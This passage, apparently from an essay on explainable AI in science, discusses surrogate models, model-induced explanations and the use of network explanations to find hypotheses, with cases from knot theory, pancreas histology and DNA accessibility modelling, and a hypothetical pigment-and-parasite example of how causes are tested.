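For instance, if three students have 12 out of 20 in Portuguese and the network predicts 9, 11 and 13 for them in mathematics, the estimate for a grade of 12 is their average, 11. The students need to be realistic. If Laura took students with a 3 in Portuguese and changed only that grade to 12, she might invent students unlike any who exist, and she would learn nothing about schools from the network's response to them. LIME and SHAP often use such unrealistic cases. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is acceptable for auditing a network but not for learning about the world.

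Laura's network is typically about three points off on the 20-point scale. Her averages suggest that mathematics grades rise with Portuguese grades mainly between 8 and 17. Outside that range she has few students, and the confidence intervals are wide. Even these intervals depend on the untestable assumption that training would find the ideal network on average.

She still doesn't know whether extra lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues describe special conditions under which such results also have a causal meaning. One is that the inputs are causally independent of each other and all influence the outcome. Another is that the researchers have measured enough to adjust for whatever influences both an input and the outcome. The pigment example meets neither condition, because the pigment has no influence on the illness and the hospitals can't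 measure the parasite. Oh and Jin could accept all this, since they don't count predictive regularities as structure.

### Surrogate models that scientists test against the world

In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) want explanation models that also hold in conditions unlike the training data. They call these "scientifically validated" surrogate models, and stress that a surrogate can match a model's responses without matching the mechanism that produces them.

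They illustrate the idea with a random forest that learns to predict the areas of rectangles from the lengths of their sides. If all the sides in the training data are between 1 and 10, the forest can never predict an area above 100, because its predictions are averages of areas from those data. A rectangle of 20 by 30 has an area of 600, so the forest's prediction is too low by at least 500. A surrogate that multiplies the sides gives the correct area.

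For large rectangles, then, the surrogate describes the world perfectly but the forest poorly. A completely faithful surrogate would have repeated the forest's mistake. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon should therefore sometimes prefer an explanation model that departs from the network, but needs measurements or a theory to tell which departures are improvements. Geometry provides the theory for rectangles. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues call developing validated surrogates for modern networks a "grand challenge" and don't claim to have met it.

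### Explanations that a model helps people find

A model can lead scientists to an explanation without being part of it. In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan call an explanation a model explanation if its core is identical to the core of the model's content. They call it model-induced if constructing or using the model was a decisive part of arriving at it.

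One of Lawler and Sullivan's examples is the honeybee, which often leaves a food source before its honey stomach is full. Biologists built a model in which bees maximise energy efficiency (the energy gained per unit used) rather than the rate of energy intake. The model reproduced the bees' behaviour, while alternative models did not. It assumes that the bee population is arbitrarily large and that generations don't overlap. Neither assumption is part of the explanation, which is only that bees trade a fuller stomach for greater efficiency. Lawler and Sullivan say the same of well-known models of fluids and rainbows, and conclude that such cases give little support to the view that explanations can contain falsehoods.

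Scientists who use a network in this way don't need it to share the structure of the phenomenon. Suppose the explanation of the pigment network makes a doctor wonder where the pigment comes from, and she discovers the parasite. The network will have led her to a correct explanation of the illness, although it never used the parasite. But her reasons for believing that explanation come from her discovery.

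Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly regard explanation methods as tools for exploration. They describe three uses:

- Finding out what a network is a model of. LIME did this when it showed that the wolf classifier was really detecting snow.
- Drawing causal conclusions about complex systems. By Freiesleben and colleagues' standards, this takes further assumptions or experiments.
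- Suggesting hypotheses about the procedure by which a system performs a task.

In a later article, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they add that explanation methods can help medical researchers refine their description of the phenomenon under study.

Exploration can be valuable even if most of the resulting hypotheses are false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 genes influence a disease and a laboratory can test only 10. If it chooses them at random, it will find an average of 0.1 genes that influence the disease. If it tests the 10 genes that an explanation ranks highest and 2 of them influence the disease, it will have found 20 times as many, even though 8 of its 10 hypotheses were false.

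Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (December 2024) claims more for these methods. Oh argues that they are justified by their part in a cycle that produces scientific understanding. Explanations suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, experiments test those hypotheses, and the results help researchers choose better explanation methods.

In a 2026 paper with Jin, Oh also requires tests, but holds that the tests themselves justify a claim about the phenomenon. The pigment example favours this later view, because the explanation of the network would have been the same if removing the pigment had cured people. Only the experiment could show whether the hypothesis was right.

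### A theorem about knots

The best-known success of this kind comes from mathematics. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe how a network helped mathematicians find a theorem about knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, which are quantities that such deformations leave unchanged. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as the volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The mathematicians suspected that the signature and the geometry were related, but they didn't know how. The work then went as follows:

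1. The team calculated the signature and many geometric invariants for large collections of knots, including a census of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings.
2. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right for about 78 per cent of the knots in the test set, far more than anyone would get by always guessing the commonest value.
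3. They used gradients, as in a saliency map, to measure how strongly the network responded to each invariant, and averaged the results over many knots. Three numbers that describe the geometry close to the knot stood out.
4. They trained a second network on these three numbers alone, and it did almost as well.
5. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, and noticed that it was roughly twice the signature.

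They conjectured that the gap between the two grows at most in proportion to the volume. With σ for the signature and constants c₁ and c₂:

|2σ − slope| < c₁·volume + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it. They then brought in another geometric invariant that the gradients had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius r, which is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere. This time they could prove a result for every knot with the right kind of geometry:

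|2σ − slope| ≤ c·volume / r³

The network showed that there was a relation to look for, and its gradients suggested which invariants to examine. Mathematicians supplied the original suspicion, the list of invariants, the formula for the slope, the counterexamples and the proof. The false conjecture also illustrates Oh and Jin's point about testing on more data. It held in every dataset the team tried, and they found exceptions only by deliberately constructing them.

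In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede argues that the network's opacity does no harm in this case because the network only guided the mathematicians' attention, while the proof justifies the theorem. In a 2021 review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the network was needed, because he thought a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. Lawler and Sullivan say that nobody would have discovered the explanation without the models that interest them, so if Davis is right, the knot theorem is at best a borderline case.

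### Two cases from biology

Scientists who study the natural world can't settle a question with a proof. In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections identifies traits of type 2 diabetes*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell from microscope images of pancreas tissue whether the donor had diabetes. They used explanation methods to find which parts of the tissue mattered, then measured those parts directly. Donors with diabetes tended to have smaller islets (the cell clusters that include insulin-producing cells) and larger clusters of fat cells.

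Because the team measured the tissue itself, people can check these associations without trusting the network or the explanation. But the measurements don't show whether the fat contributes to diabetes, whether diabetes changes the fat, or whether something else, such as obesity, affects both.

Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing causes in *ChromBPNet*. They trained networks to predict from a DNA sequence how accessible each stretch of it is to the proteins that switch genes on and off. Laboratories measure this with enzymes that act on accessible DNA. The enzymes also act more readily on some sequences than others, so a network learns this bias along with the biology, and a faithful explanation would include both without distinguishing them.

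The researchers knew about this problem from biochemistry. They first trained a small network on regions where the measurements mostly reflect the enzyme's preferences, then trained a larger one to account for the rest. They also compared the predicted effects of genetic variants with measured effects. Some of these measurements came from experiments in which scientists put different versions of a sequence into cells and recorded how active a gene became. Because these experiments change the DNA itself, they can show that a sequence affects gene activity in the cell and not just the network's predictions.

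### Evidence that a possible cause is an actual one

Oh and Jin mention several kinds of evidence that could justify a claim about structure: independent theory, evidence from similar systems that scientists already understand, mechanisms with earlier empirical support, and interventions on the phenomenon. They don't say how much evidence is enough, which depends on the claim, as the pigment example shows.

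| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| People with the pigment are ill | Blood tests and diagnoses from new patients |
| The pigment causes the illness | A trial that removes the pigment and leaves the parasite |
| The parasite causes the illness | A trial that kills the parasite, together with the trial on the pigment |
| The parasite causes the illness by destroying red blood cells | Experiments that protect the cells in infected animals |

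Doctors need both the drug trial and the filter trial to test whether the parasite causes the illness. The drug kills the parasite but also clears the pigment, so either change could explain why patients recover. Doctors can rule out the pigment only if patients remain ill after the filter removes it. Even then, they know that the parasite causes the illness but need further experiments on the steps in between to learn how.

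Astronomers and geologists can seldom carry out such trials, but they can look for natural cases in which the suspected cause or its usual companion occurs without the other. If some people absorbed the same pigment from a food and stayed well, for example, doctors would have good reason to doubt that it was harmful, and they wouldn't need to filter anyone's blood. An established theory can also help, for instance if chemists know that the pigment doesn't react with anything in the body. The network can't provide this evidence, because the pigment and the parasite always occur together in its training data.
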